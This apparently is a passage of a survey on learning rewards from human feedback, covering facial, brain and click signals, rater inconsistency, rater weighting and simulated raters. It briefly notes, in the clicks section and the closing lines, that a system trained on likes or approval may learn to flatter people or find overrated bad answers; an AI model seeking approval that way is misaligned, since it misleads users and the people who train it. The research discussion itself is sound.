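The best program came close to the human learners, who had an advantage because they also saw their score after each round. The assumptions about what was left unsaid helped most with descriptions. In a separate test that used only descriptions, the program scored 58.2% with these assumptions and 40.6% without them.

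The neural network misinterpreted negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data. Such errors could be serious, because a warning that yellow shapes are bad might send the robot towards them.

Teachers judged past behaviour in 63% of rounds, described the shapes in 34% and named a better action in 6%. They mostly began with descriptions and moved to praise as the learner improved. A reward based only on praise and criticism would have missed most of their early teaching.

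### What a face reveals

A facial expression takes no effort to give, but it doesn't specify what the person is reacting to, and its meaning varies. A smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether a program could learn to read such reactions as rewards.

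Researchers showed 17 people a simulated taxi that gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The observers' pay depended on the taxi's points, so they had a reason to care. They knew a camera was recording their reactions, but nobody asked them to teach the taxi. Software measured their facial movements and head motion, and a neural network learned to predict from these which of the three rewards the taxi had just received. The network had no information about the taxi, so the researchers could also apply it to other tasks.

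On new recordings of the same people, the network ranked the three events significantly better than chance. Ten new observers then watched a taxi that used their reactions to work out which object carried which reward. In nine of the ten sessions the taxi earned more than one that moved at random, and in seven it came to favour an assignment of rewards that leads to the best behaviour. The latter result is less impressive than it sounds, because three rewards can be assigned to three objects in only six ways. The network also transferred to recordings of a robot sorting rubbish. When the researchers combined the reactions of all observers, its ranking of eight attempts had a correlation of 0.70 with the correct one.

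The researchers' payment scheme set the amounts of 6, 1 and 5, and the observers' faces only helped to choose among them. The network could learn what people look like when they lose 5 points in this game, but this doesn't show how much a similar frown should count elsewhere. Six of the researchers also tried to rank the events by watching the observers' faces. Their average correlation with the correct ranking was 0.21, and only one did clearly better than chance.

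Later studies improved the measurement. In *Why the face?* (2025), Parreira, Bremers and colleagues used a neck-worn camera to record bystanders' faces from below the chin. Their program detected robot errors better than standard methods did, and worked especially well for people whose reactions were already in its training data. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) also reports success at detecting repeated errors, but includes no test on entirely new people. A robot that reads faces may therefore need some training on each user's reactions.

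These studies mostly try to predict events that the researchers defined, such as a crash or a robot error. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025) used people's own judgements instead. Forty people each had six conversations about recipes with a robot that sometimes interrupted, made irrelevant comments or gave too much or too little information. After replying to each of the robot's utterances, they pressed a button to show whether they considered the utterance a mistake. They marked 27.2% of about 2,600 exchanges as containing a mistake.

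No program tested could tell from silent video which exchanges contained a mistake. The best one scored 0.48 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A similar program scored 0.78 on short clips chosen because the people in them looked either obviously confused or neutral, so the method could recognise a clear expression. Seventeen people who watched 20 of the exchanges without sound did no better. They were right 56% of the time, and would have been right 70% of the time if they had always answered "no mistake".

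Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it. The experiment may have made this more common, because people who can press a button have less reason to frown, and the robot never responded to their expressions. Even so, better cameras cannot detect disapproval that people don't show on their faces.

### Measuring approval in the brain

A brain signal might reveal a judgement that a person doesn't express. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025), 25 people watched or controlled a simulated robot arm, a lunar lander or a video-game bird while wearing a headband. The headband shone infrared light through the forehead to measure changes in blood flow at the front of the brain. Programs then estimated how good the action was from several seconds of this signal.

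Finer grades were harder to recover. The programs' average F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.67 for two levels of performance and 0.46 for three. Blood flow also differs between people, and adjusting the programs with a little data from the person being assessed raised the scores by 17% for two levels and 41% for three.

Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used recordings from 21 people to help train a simulated robot to pick up a cube and put it in the right place. They added the decoded signal at different points in the algorithm:

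| Where the signal went | Effect on learning |
|---|---|
| The reward | Little or none |
| The choice of which past experiences to practise on | Small improvement |
| The estimated value of an action | Clear improvement |

The improvement shrank when the researchers added random errors to the signal, so it came from the recordings. The signal helped only early in training. Three levels generally worked less well than two, but the two-level signal lost its advantage when the researchers added errors to it. A third level could have carried more information, but the decoder made too many mistakes for the robot to benefit. A continuous score did best in one condition, when people only watched the robot, but did poorly when they controlled it.

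*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used brain responses as a reward to train a simulated robot arm. The arm did much better than one with only a sparse programmed reward, and about as well as one with a detailed programmed reward. How useful a brain signal is may therefore depend on how much guidance the robot already has.

However, the blood-flow decoders learned to predict how good an action was by the researchers' standard, which may differ from the person's own opinion. For the continuous score, that standard was the average distance between the action and what ten near-optimal programs would have done. If someone preferred a slower and gentler robot, the decoder would treat that preference as noise. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that they assume people agree with the near-optimal programs. Even a perfect decoder would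 only reproduce the standard, which the researchers could use directly. To learn something new about people, they would need labels from the people themselves.

### Clicks, follow-up questions and coming back

Clicks are easier to record than brain signals, but most people click only when they feel like it. Suppose 1,000 people see each of two answers. Answer A gets 20 likes and disappoints the other 980. Answer B gets 10 likes and satisfies the other 990, who carry on with their work. A reward model that predicts likes gives A twice the reward of B. In the recipe conversations, by contrast, people judged every exchange, so an unmarked exchange meant they saw no mistake.

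A dislike button would correct the ranking only if disappointed people used it. The reward would also change whenever people's clicking habits did. Cobot's satisfied users, for example, stopped rewarding what they liked. A program trained on likes may learn to flatter people.

Follow-up messages are ambiguous too. Someone who asks "Can you explain the second step?" may have become interested or may not have understood the explanation. Counting messages or minutes of use rewards interest and confusion equally, and penalises an answer so clear that the person has nothing left to ask. The content of the message is more informative, but it has to be interpreted in the same way as a remark.

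Continued use has a similar problem. For *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a coffee robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 39 orders by 49 people, some of them in groups. The robot sometimes left out the cup or the capsule. In six of the 13 visits with more than one error, people turned to their phones, read the consent forms or walked away. Three of the seven people who started repeat visits did similar things. The people who saw several errors may have lost patience, while some of the returning visitors may have trusted the robot to finish without them. A reward based on attention would count both as disapproval.

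Physical help was a much clearer sign of an error. People helped the robot this way during 44% of its errors and never at other times. Even this signal would be hard to train on, because people took an average of 19 seconds to react to an error, with wide variation. An algorithm that assigns credit to the last few seconds would often penalise the wrong action. Some people also caused further errors by helping, since the robot couldn't recognise what they had done.

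### A model in place of the rater

Designers can also use a model instead of a person to give the ratings. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), Luu, Lee and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rate a robot's behaviour. The model received one or more images and a description of the task, such as "open the drawer". It analysed the images, then chose a rating, such as "bad", "average" or "good".

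Luu and colleagues trained a reward model on these ratings with the class-based method of White and colleagues, but made two main changes. Almost all behaviour is bad early in training, so a reward model can fit the data by predicting a bad rating for everything. To counter this, they included examples from every rating level in each batch, as R4 does, and gave rare levels more weight.

The other change limits the damage from wrong ratings. If Q is the probability that the reward model gives to the rating Gemini chose, the two losses for one example are:

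original loss = −ln Q

new loss = 2(1 − Q)

With Q at 50%, the original loss is 0.69 and the new one is 1. With Q at 1%, which is likely when Gemini has made an obvious mistake, the original loss rises nearly sevenfold to 4.61, while the new one about doubles to 1.98. A few absurd ratings therefore have less influence. This change improved results the most.

The researchers tested the method on three simulated manipulation tasks and four types of household task, and it did better than the other methods on six of the seven. In one of those other methods, Gemini compared two attempts instead of rating one. That method did about as well at opening a drawer, but did poorly on the other tasks and learned almost nothing useful in the household ones. For picking up and putting down household objects, Gemini's ratings worked better than the simulator's own sparse reward, probably because they also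 gave credit for partial progress. A real robot trained with the ratings opened a drawer in 60% of attempts, compared with 37% for one trained with a sparse reward.

Luu and colleagues varied the number of rating levels in two tasks, and four levels worked less well than two or three in both. Two were best for sweeping a puck into a hole, where it is either in or not, and three were best for a drawer task, since a drawer can be partly open. They suspect that Gemini's ratings became less consistent with four levels. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, so newer models may handle finer scales better.

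The ratings measure how well the result matches a one-sentence description. For the simulated manipulation tasks, the researchers removed the robot from the images to focus Gemini's ratings on the object. These ratings therefore could not reflect whether the robot hit the table along the way, which a person watching might mind a great deal. Adding "without touching the table" to the description would make no difference, because the images don't show the robot.

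### Distance, time and exchange rates

Physical measurements avoid the problem of inconsistent ratings, and a reward based on a single one needs no further judgement about what to trade for what. Most tasks involve at least two. Suppose a robot arm can press a button quickly, taking 2 seconds and landing 6 mm from the centre, or carefully, taking 5 seconds and landing 1 mm from the centre. To combine distance and time, the designer has to decide how many millimetres a second is worth:

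reward = −(distance in mm + rate × time in seconds)

| Exchange rate | Quick press | Careful press | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm per second | −8 | −6 | Careful |
| 2 mm per second | −10 | −11 | Quick |

The ranking reverses at about 1.7 mm per second. The measurements are exact and the same in both rows, so more precise instruments would not settle which press is better.

A designer who adds the two measurements has still chosen a rate, perhaps without noticing. Adding millimetres to seconds sets the rate at 1 mm per second, and the careful press scores higher. If the sensor reports centimetres instead, accuracy counts for a tenth as much. The sum is then −2.6 for the quick press and −5.1 for the careful one, so the quick press scores higher.

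The taxi game also set an exchange rate between passengers and collisions, with 6 points gained for each passenger and 5 lost for each parked car hit. A taxi that picks up ten passengers and hits six parked cars earns 30 points, while one that picks up four passengers and hits nothing earns 24. If each collision lost 7 points instead, the reckless taxi would earn only 18. Observers were paid at the original rate, so they had a financial reason to be pleased with the reckless taxi even if they disliked its driving.

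The natural way to find a rate is to ask people when two results are equally good. If someone would accept up to 3 extra seconds for landing 5 mm closer to the centre, the rate is 5/3, or about 1.7 mm per second. But the rate may not be the same at every distance. If the button has a radius of 4 mm, landing 3 mm from the centre instead of 5 mm makes the press work, while landing 1 mm away instead of 3 mm hardly matters. The designer would then need a curve instead of a constant rate, or a separate reward for success.

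Money can serve as a common unit for different things, as in the stated payments that Whitfill and Slocum collected. It works less well when people differ in how much money means to them. Suppose a cleaning robot doesn't know which of two people it is working for and considers both equally likely. The first would pay $10 to have the kitchen cleaned thoroughly instead of quickly. The second is very rich and would pay $1,000 for the opposite. On average, quick cleaning is ahead by $495.

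Measured in time, the same preferences favor thorough cleaning by an average of 10 minutes, because the first person would give up 30 minutes for thorough cleaning and the second would give up 10 minutes for quick cleaning. Measuring in dollars gives the most influence to the person who cares least about a dollar. The value of a mixture, such as a minute of time plus a small share of a day's income, may vary less from person to person. The choice of unit still determines how much each person's wishes count, and the same problem arises when one machine serves many people.

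### Testing a derived reward

A designer can test a derived reward by asking which changes in the measure leave the person's judgement unchanged. Converting a distance to centimetres doesn't change what anyone thinks of a button press, so it shouldn't change the ranking either. Neither should a more effusive writing style or a friend standing next to the user. Groups visiting the coffee robot spoke an average of 68.6 sentences per visit, while people on their own spoke 3.1, so a reward based on the amount of talk would mostly measure whether someone had company.

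Smiles at the coffee robot fail this test, because a smile alone is not enough to tell approval from amusement. People smiled at 26 of the robot's 43 errors (60%). They also smiled outside errors in 62% of the 39 visits, for at least 24 more smiles. A robot that took every smile as approval would have been wrong at 26 errors, and one that took every smile as a sign of error would have been wrong at least 24 times. The two percentages do not show that smiles are equally common at both times, because a reaction to an error lasted about 9 seconds and a visit lasted more than 5 minutes.

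The test also works in reverse, by looking for changes in judgement that the measure misses. Grimaces occurred at 21% of errors and never outside them, so a grimace was a reliable sign of an error. But a reward based on grimaces would have missed the other 79%. Combining grimaces with physical help would catch more errors if some of them drew help but no grimace.

Expectations complicate both approval and disapproval as signals. Some returning visitors gave a thumbs up or said "oh it worked this time" when the robot got a step right that it had previously got wrong. A new visitor might not have reacted to the same unremarkable step. This difference in reactions is an error to correct if the designer wants to know how good the action was, but it is the information the algorithm needs if the designer wants an advantage.

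Either way, the designer needs some direct judgements to compare the measure with. Janssens and colleagues needed their participants' button presses to discover that faces did not reveal disapproval. A designer could ask for direct judgements on a small random sample of cases.

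## How unreliable are untrained raters, and what can be done about it?

Direct judgements are a good check on a derived reward only if raters are consistent. In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) tested raters' consistency by having 90 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judge the same robot movements twice. They screened out likely click bots but required no special skill.

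### The same hundred clips, twice

The workers watched 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half of the workers labelled the movement in each clip "good" or "bad", and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The last hundred clips repeated the first hundred. The instructions didn't mention the repetition, and three robotics experts who tried the task beforehand didn't notice it.

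| Type of feedback | Same answer both times | Expected by chance | Share of the gap between chance and 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" or "bad" | 76.3% | 50% | 53% |
| 0 to 10, exactly the same | 25.2% | 9% | 18% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% | 26% | 44% |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% | 40% | 63% |

The last two columns, which are not from the paper, correct for chance on the assumption that workers used every value equally often. After this correction, scores are less consistent than binary labels if they have to match exactly or within one point, but slightly more consistent if they only have to match within two points. The correction depends on how much of the scale a worker used. Someone who gave only scores from 6 to 10, equally often, would repeat a score to within two points 76% of the time by chance. Some workers favoured high scores, but most used the scale in a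 more balanced way.

Inattention may explain part of the inconsistency. For example, if a fifth of the workers clicked at random, the others must have given the same binary label again about 83% of the time.

Many workers also changed their standards. Between the two halves, the average moved by more than 0.5 points for 41 of the 45 workers who gave scores, and by more than 5 percentage points for 33 of the 45 who gave binary labels. Random slips of the observed size would typically move an average over 100 clips by only about 0.2 points, so they can explain few of the shifts in scores. They would typically move the average for binary labels by about 5 percentage points, so they could explain some of those shifts. Of the 74 workers with these shifts, 48 became more generous. Yu, Aronson and colleagues suggest that people expected the robot to do well at such a simple task.

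A significance test detected a change in 27 of the workers who gave scores and 15 of those who gave binary labels. This doesn't necessarily mean that scores drift more, since scores can record small changes that a binary label hides.

On average, a worker's scores also differed significantly from those of 84% of the other workers who gave scores. For binary labels, the figure was 58%. Everyone watched the same clips, so the robot's behaviour cannot explain these differences.

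Even so, scores were not detectably worse than binary labels as a guide to what the robot should learn. The researchers used a programmed reward to calculate the learning targets of TAMER (an action's value), COACH (its advantage) and policy shaping (its rank among the available actions). Scores and binary labels did not differ significantly in how well they correlated with any of these targets. That doesn't prove they are equally good, and the correlations varied more for scores. Scoring took hardly any extra time, averaging just under 30 minutes for the whole task, compared with 29 minutes and 22 seconds for binary labels.

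### Four kinds of error

Suppose a movement of the robot arm deserves a 6. A rater who gives it an 8 now but would give it a 5 ten minutes later has made a random error. A rater who adds two points to everything has a personal scale. A rater who gives such movements a 6 at first and an 8 by the end has drifted. If the camera angle makes the arm look closer to the button than it is, so that everyone gives an 8, the raters share a bias.

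Averaging removes random slips because they point in different directions. If a slip is typically 2 points, the average of 100 raters is typically off by 2/√100, or 0.2 points. But if all 100 raters share a bias of 2 points, their average is also off by 2 points. Majority votes on comparisons can even make a shared bias worse:

| Number of raters | Majority is right if each rater is right 70% of the time | Majority is right if each rater is right 40% of the time |
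|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

The last column describes a pair of clips that misleads most people, so each extra vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, 2023) cites a case in which raters could not judge depth in a flat video, so a robot could win approval for something that only looked right on screen.

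For the same reason, a stable average can still be wrong. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human judgements into random halves and compared the preferences estimated from each half. The reliability was about 0.97, where 1 is perfect, so random errors had largely averaged out. A bias shared by all the raters would appear in both halves, so it would not lower this figure.

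Averaging also evens out differences in how people use the scale, if everyone judges the same clips. Otherwise, a poor clip judged by a generous rater can score higher than a good clip judged by a strict one. If raters drift towards generosity as they work and all see the clips in the same order, the later clips get higher averages than they deserve. Showing each rater the clips in a different random order spreads this error evenly across the clips.

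### Rescaling each rater's scores

The usual correction for raters' personal scales is to subtract each rater's average from their scores and divide by their standard deviation. If one rater's scores average 8 with a standard deviation of 1, and another's average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, a 9 from the first and a 6 from the second both become +1. As with the stated payments that Whitfill and Slocum collected, the correction also removes real differences if one rater judged better behaviour. Having everyone score a few of the same clips would show how much of the difference comes from the raters themselves.

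Yu, Aronson and colleagues designed a more elaborate filter called STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics), which works out the score at which each rater's approval begins. It splits a rater's first 20 scores at their average, counting those above it as approval and the rest as criticism. It then tries each new score in both groups and puts it in whichever leaves the groups further apart. If the groups don't overlap, this distance is the gap between their averages.

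Suppose a rater's approving scores so far are 7, 8, 8 and 9, and the critical ones are 2, 3, 4 and 5. The rater now gives a 6. Adding it to the approving scores gives averages of 7.6 and 3.5, a gap of 4.1. Adding it to the critical ones gives averages of 8 and 4, a gap of 4. The first gap is slightly larger, so the 6 counts as approval. For a stricter rater who gives two points less for everything, a 4 would count as approval. If the groups start to overlap, the filter can also move borderline scores from one group to the other.

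STEADY then turns each score into a weight, positive for approval and negative for criticism. A score between the two groups' averages gets a weight below 1, and a score beyond its own group's average, away from the other group, gets a weight between 1 and 2. In the example, a 9 is strong approval and a 7 weak approval. The printed formula would give a 6 more weight than a 7. This looks like a misprint, because the stated aim is to reduce the weight of scores near the other group.

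To test the filter, the researchers trained a TAMER agent on each worker's feedback and ran it ten times on the real robot, where the return could range from −50 to 14. They also tried three simpler ways of using the scores:

| How the algorithm used the scores | Average return compared with binary labels |
|---|---|
| STEADY | +4.22 |
| Above 5 is good, the rest bad | −0.77 |
| Each score minus 5 | −0.90 |
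| Above the average of the last 20 is good, the rest bad | −1.85 |

Scores were better than binary labels only with the filter. The moving average probably did worst because it treats steady good behaviour as bad. If a rater gives twenty good movements in a row an 8, the average is 8, so another 8 is not above it.

The experiment doesn't show whether sorting the scores or weighting them made the difference, because no version used just one of them. It also covered only one simple task. The robot learned from stored judgements, so the workers never reacted to what it had learned.

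The boundary between approval and criticism is a learned threshold, and a scale with more levels needs several. *Beyond Binary Preferences* uses ordinal regression to learn these thresholds. Fitting a separate set for each rater would be a natural way to handle raters who use the scale differently, but the paper's noise tests included no consistently strict or generous raters.

Another option is to keep only the order of a rater's scores. If a rater gives a 7 and then a 5 shortly afterwards, the first movement was probably better, whether the rater is strict or generous, and slow drift hardly matters over such a short time. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) turned live scores into comparisons and trained reward models on them. This worked significantly better than learning from the scores directly in three test environments. A version that combined the reward models of many users by voting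 did better than a reward designed by experts. The conversion discards how far apart the scores are, so this result supports grades as a convenient way to collect comparisons more than as a measure of how strongly a rater approves.

### When a rater's standards change during training

Drift is harder to correct when a machine learns from each score as it arrives. Suppose a rater gives an 8 to quick movements that brush the table, notices after 200 of them that the table is scratched, and gives such movements a 2 from then on. If the algorithm averages all scores equally, the average takes another 200 scores to fall to 5. If it instead moves its prediction a fifth of the way toward each new score, the prediction falls below 5 after four scores. But this second algorithm also reacts strongly to random slips, so a single mistaken 2 would lower its prediction from 8 to 6.8.

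In this example the later scores are the right ones, so it would be best to correct the 200 earlier ones. A designer who has stored the recordings can do this, then refit the reward model. However, the policy has already learned from the old rewards and may need retraining from an earlier saved version, which can be expensive for a large model.

The designer also has to notice when a rater's scores change. Showing the rater some old clips again would reveal this, and the rater could then say which score to keep. The newer score shouldn't always replace the older one, because the rater may have learned something since the first score or may just be tired. Comparisons can reveal contradictions without repeating a pair. If a rater with a fixed ranking prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one answer must be wrong, but the answers don't show which.

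A rater may also deliberately give the same action a lower score, because people grade partly by what the learner usually does, as they did with virtual dogs in a study by MacGlashan and colleagues. Showing the rater the same recording each time, with the same description of the learner's ability, would help to distinguish deliberate changes in score from unreliability.

### How often do language-model raters agree?

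People are also inconsistent when they judge text, even answers to their own questions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers that used personal information about them with answers that did not. Three days later, ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Stronger preferences may be more stable, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless tested their reward model only on the "much better" pairs.

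Agreement between raters depends on the subject. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

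The paper's practical upper bound of 71.4% for any model trained on these labels is too low. If each expert independently gives the right answer 83% of the time, two experts agree about 71% of the time, but a perfect model would match a single expert in 83% of cases and the majority of three in 92%. The paper's system reached 65.7%, so it may have more room for improvement than the 71.4% bound suggests.

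Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, asked whether experts and crowd workers prefer different responses. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, two experts and two crowd workers judged each pair. The two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time. On the 2,885 comparisons where the raters within each group agreed, the groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

This looks like a difference between experts and crowd workers, but random slips could produce almost the same result. Suppose every rater picks the better response 67% of the time, declares a tie 17% of the time and picks the worse response 16% of the time. Two raters would disagree half the time, and if two pairs of raters were each unanimous, the pairs would pick opposite winners 9% of the time. Slips would explain less if some comparisons were much easier than others. Comparing experts with other experts in the same way would show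 how much disagreement to expect within a group. The two groups also ranked the dataset's six language models in the same order, as they would if their slips averaged out. Jha warns, though, that a ranking of more models would be less stable.

Some groups of raters agree almost perfectly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people judged 300 language-model responses, and the average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.967. This figure is not comparable with a percentage of agreement, and correlations tend to be higher when the responses vary widely in quality.

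Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some inconsistent answers don't reflect a preference. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave harmfulness ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, although the requests differed mainly in wording. When two prompts had equivalent meanings, their ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Raters' personal characteristics explained little or none of this inconsistency, so recruiters could not easily screen for it.

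The more consistent half of the raters were also more severe, giving harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is a directional bias and not just random noise. But the limits of the scale could produce part of this pattern. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale, whose ratings can move in both directions. Removing inconsistent raters would then favour severe ones without making the verdicts more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

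### Giving some raters more weight

If some raters are more accurate than others, a majority vote wastes information. Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time prefers A, while two raters who are each right 60% of the time prefer B. B wins the vote, but the odds are 4 to 1 that A is better. The first rater's choice alone would make the odds 9 to 1 in favour of A, and the other two choices reduce them by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

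Nobody knows the raters' accuracy in advance, but an algorithm can estimate it. The algorithm starts with the majority answers, estimates each rater's accuracy by comparing their answers with these, then recalculates the answers with more weight on the accurate raters. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) alternates in this way between estimating the true preferences and each rater's reliability. Shejole and Agarwal (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate reliability together with the rewards, and report that their method copes well with workers who answer at random or deliberately give wrong answers.

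*RE-PO* (2025) estimated the reliability of each of the 227 people who labelled the MultiPref dataset and used these estimates in DPO training. Scores on the AlpacaEval benchmark, adjusted for answer length, rose from 36.7 to 41.1 for one language model and from 28.8 to 31.8 for another. These gains are larger than those from most loss functions that use degrees of preference, though the experiments used different data and models. AlpacaEval uses a language model as its judge, so the improvement may partly reflect that model's biases.

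Some raters may be consistently wrong, for example because they have misread the instructions and mark the worse option every time. Their answers are useful if the algorithm reverses them. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, add a trust value α for each rater to the Bradley-Terry formula:

p(rater picks A over B) = σ(α × (r_A − r_B))

If A's reward is 1 point higher than B's, a rater with a trust value (α) of 2 has an 88% chance of picking A. With an α of 0 the chance is 50%, so the rater's answer has no influence on the rewards. With an α of −2 it is 12%, so a vote for B counts as evidence for A. The algorithm learns the trust values and the rewards together. A rater's α rises when their answers agree with the current rewards and falls when they don't.

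Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value in the formula leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the answers alone aren't enough to distinguish reliable raters from those who reverse their answers. Hosseini and colleagues therefore assume that reliable raters outnumber reversed ones. In simulations where this was true, the method got the signs right about 99% of the time, and it led to better policies than weighting all raters equally on four simulated robot tasks. But all the raters were simulated, and people who reverse every answer are probably rare.

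All of these methods score each rater by agreement with the others, so none of them can correct a bias that most raters share. If a camera angle misleads nine raters out of ten, the tenth looks unreliable and loses influence. Someone with sincere but unusual preferences can also lose influence. The algorithm would have a standard that doesn't depend on the majority if a few clips had answers known from another source, such as a sensor that shows whether the arm reached the button.

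### Can training make raters more reliable?

Clear instructions can make raters rely less on personal scales by giving each level a common meaning, as the HelpSteer instructions do. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that guidelines generally seem to improve label quality. Examples need careful selection, though, because they can influence every later judgement, and misleading ones can create a bias that all the raters share.

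Paying raters more seems to help less. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues cite several studies in which performance bonuses did not improve labels, and others in which higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. They also describe habits that a designer can work around, such as preferring the first or last option, choosing the same answer repeatedly and judging a clip by contrast with the one before it. Random ordering helps with some of these, and shorter sessions may limit fatigue.

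Training can also teach people to judge in the way an algorithm assumes. In three studies, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues showed people quantities from the algorithm's model of preferences, trained them to follow that model, or changed the wording of the question. All three had significant effects. This can make a reward model easier to fit, but only if the designer's account of what people should judge is right. A rater trained to add up points for each step may stop objecting to problems the points don't cover.

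Training raters also has limits, because designers don't always agree with each other. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues cite a language-model project in which hired raters agreed with the researchers on 46% of summaries, while the researchers agreed with each other on only about 60% of a small set of labelling tasks.

### Raters who use AI

Crowd workers can now ask a language model for the answer. To prevent this, *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of how people judge posts about well-being, told workers not to use AI, blocked automated browser agents and flagged anyone who selected and copied the text of a post. It acknowledges that no procedure can rule out AI use completely. Copied answers are hard to detect with consistency checks, because a model may answer more consistently than a person.

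Even raters who make the final decision may follow a model's suggestion. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowd workers provided more than 7,000 labels for subjective tasks, some of them after seeing suggestions from a language model. Workers who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted the suggested label, so their labels as a whole moved towards the model's. A model tested against these labels had F1 scores up to 0.56 higher in some categories than when it was tested against labels made without suggestions.

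Raters who copy the same source make the same mistakes. Suppose five raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, so their majority is right 84% of the time. Three of them then start copying a model that is right 75% of the time. Each of the three becomes more accurate, but together they always outvote the other two, so the majority is now right only 75% of the time. The three also agree with each other perfectly, so an algorithm that estimates reliability from agreement would rate them the most reliable.

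Some developers instead plan for AI to do part of the labeling. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models labeled pairs of responses using nearly the same guidelines as the human raters, whose version also covered the use of language models and web search. If developers recorded when a rater used a model, they could at least check whether those labels differ from the rest.

### Simulated raters and real ones

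Much of the evidence for learning from human feedback comes from programs that stand in for people. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) surveyed 45 preference-learning studies published between 2012 and 2024. Fewer than half tested their algorithms on people other than the authors, and only 41% of those included non-experts. At most nine studies therefore show how an algorithm works with the kind of rater who might eventually use it. Exceptions include Muslimani and Taylor's own experiment with 16 people and the eight-person test of R4 by Kharyal and colleagues.

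Simulated raters answer at once, and the researcher knows the reward behind their answers, so it is easy to measure how well an algorithm recovers that reward. *B-Pref* (2021) made them more realistic by adding various kinds of irrational behaviour. The choice of errors can change how well a method appears to work. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2026), in *PB²*, found that existing methods did much worse when raters made mistakes about similar behaviours, where people are most likely to make them.

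Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared the two kinds of rater directly. A simulated two-legged robot learned to stand, walk or run from ten rounds of comparisons. The simulated rater always preferred the clip with the higher programmed reward. The human label was the majority answer of 50 people, drawn from a crowd of 2,033. The table shows the robot's return as a share of what it achieved when trained directly on the programmed reward:

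| Stage and source of labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round, people | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| After the first round, program | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| After the last round, people | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last round, program | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

At first, when the robot's movements were close to random, people taught it better than the program did. Metcalf and colleagues suggest this was because people could declare a tie, while the program always rated one clip slightly higher. Human judgements can also reward progress that a programmed reward misses, which may be why Christiano and colleagues found that human feedback sometimes worked better than the true reward.

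By the end, the program's feedback produced better results than people's, even though people's agreement with each other, corrected for chance, had risen from about 0.1 to 0.45. Random slips probably don't explain the gap, since they should largely cancel out among 50 people. The crowd may have shared a bias or wanted something different from what the program rewarded. For example, the robot that people taught to walk ran instead, with both feet leaving the ground. The test also favoured the program because it measured success by the program's own reward.

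Metcalf and colleagues also tried training on only the 100 pairs with the highest agreement in the first round. For standing and walking, this gave returns of 0.55 and 0.56, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for 100 pairs chosen at random. For running, the two methods were about equal. Pairs with the lowest agreement gave worse results than random pairs on all three tasks. One possible reason is that a reward model learns little about close cases from the easiest pairs, while the most disputed pairs contain too many errors. Removing every disagreement to get cleaner data may therefore make the robot perform worse.

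## What goes wrong when a system is trained to win approval?

Training makes highly rated behaviour more common, whatever the reason for the rating. If raters score some bad answers too highly, an algorithm that searches for high ratings will find those answers.

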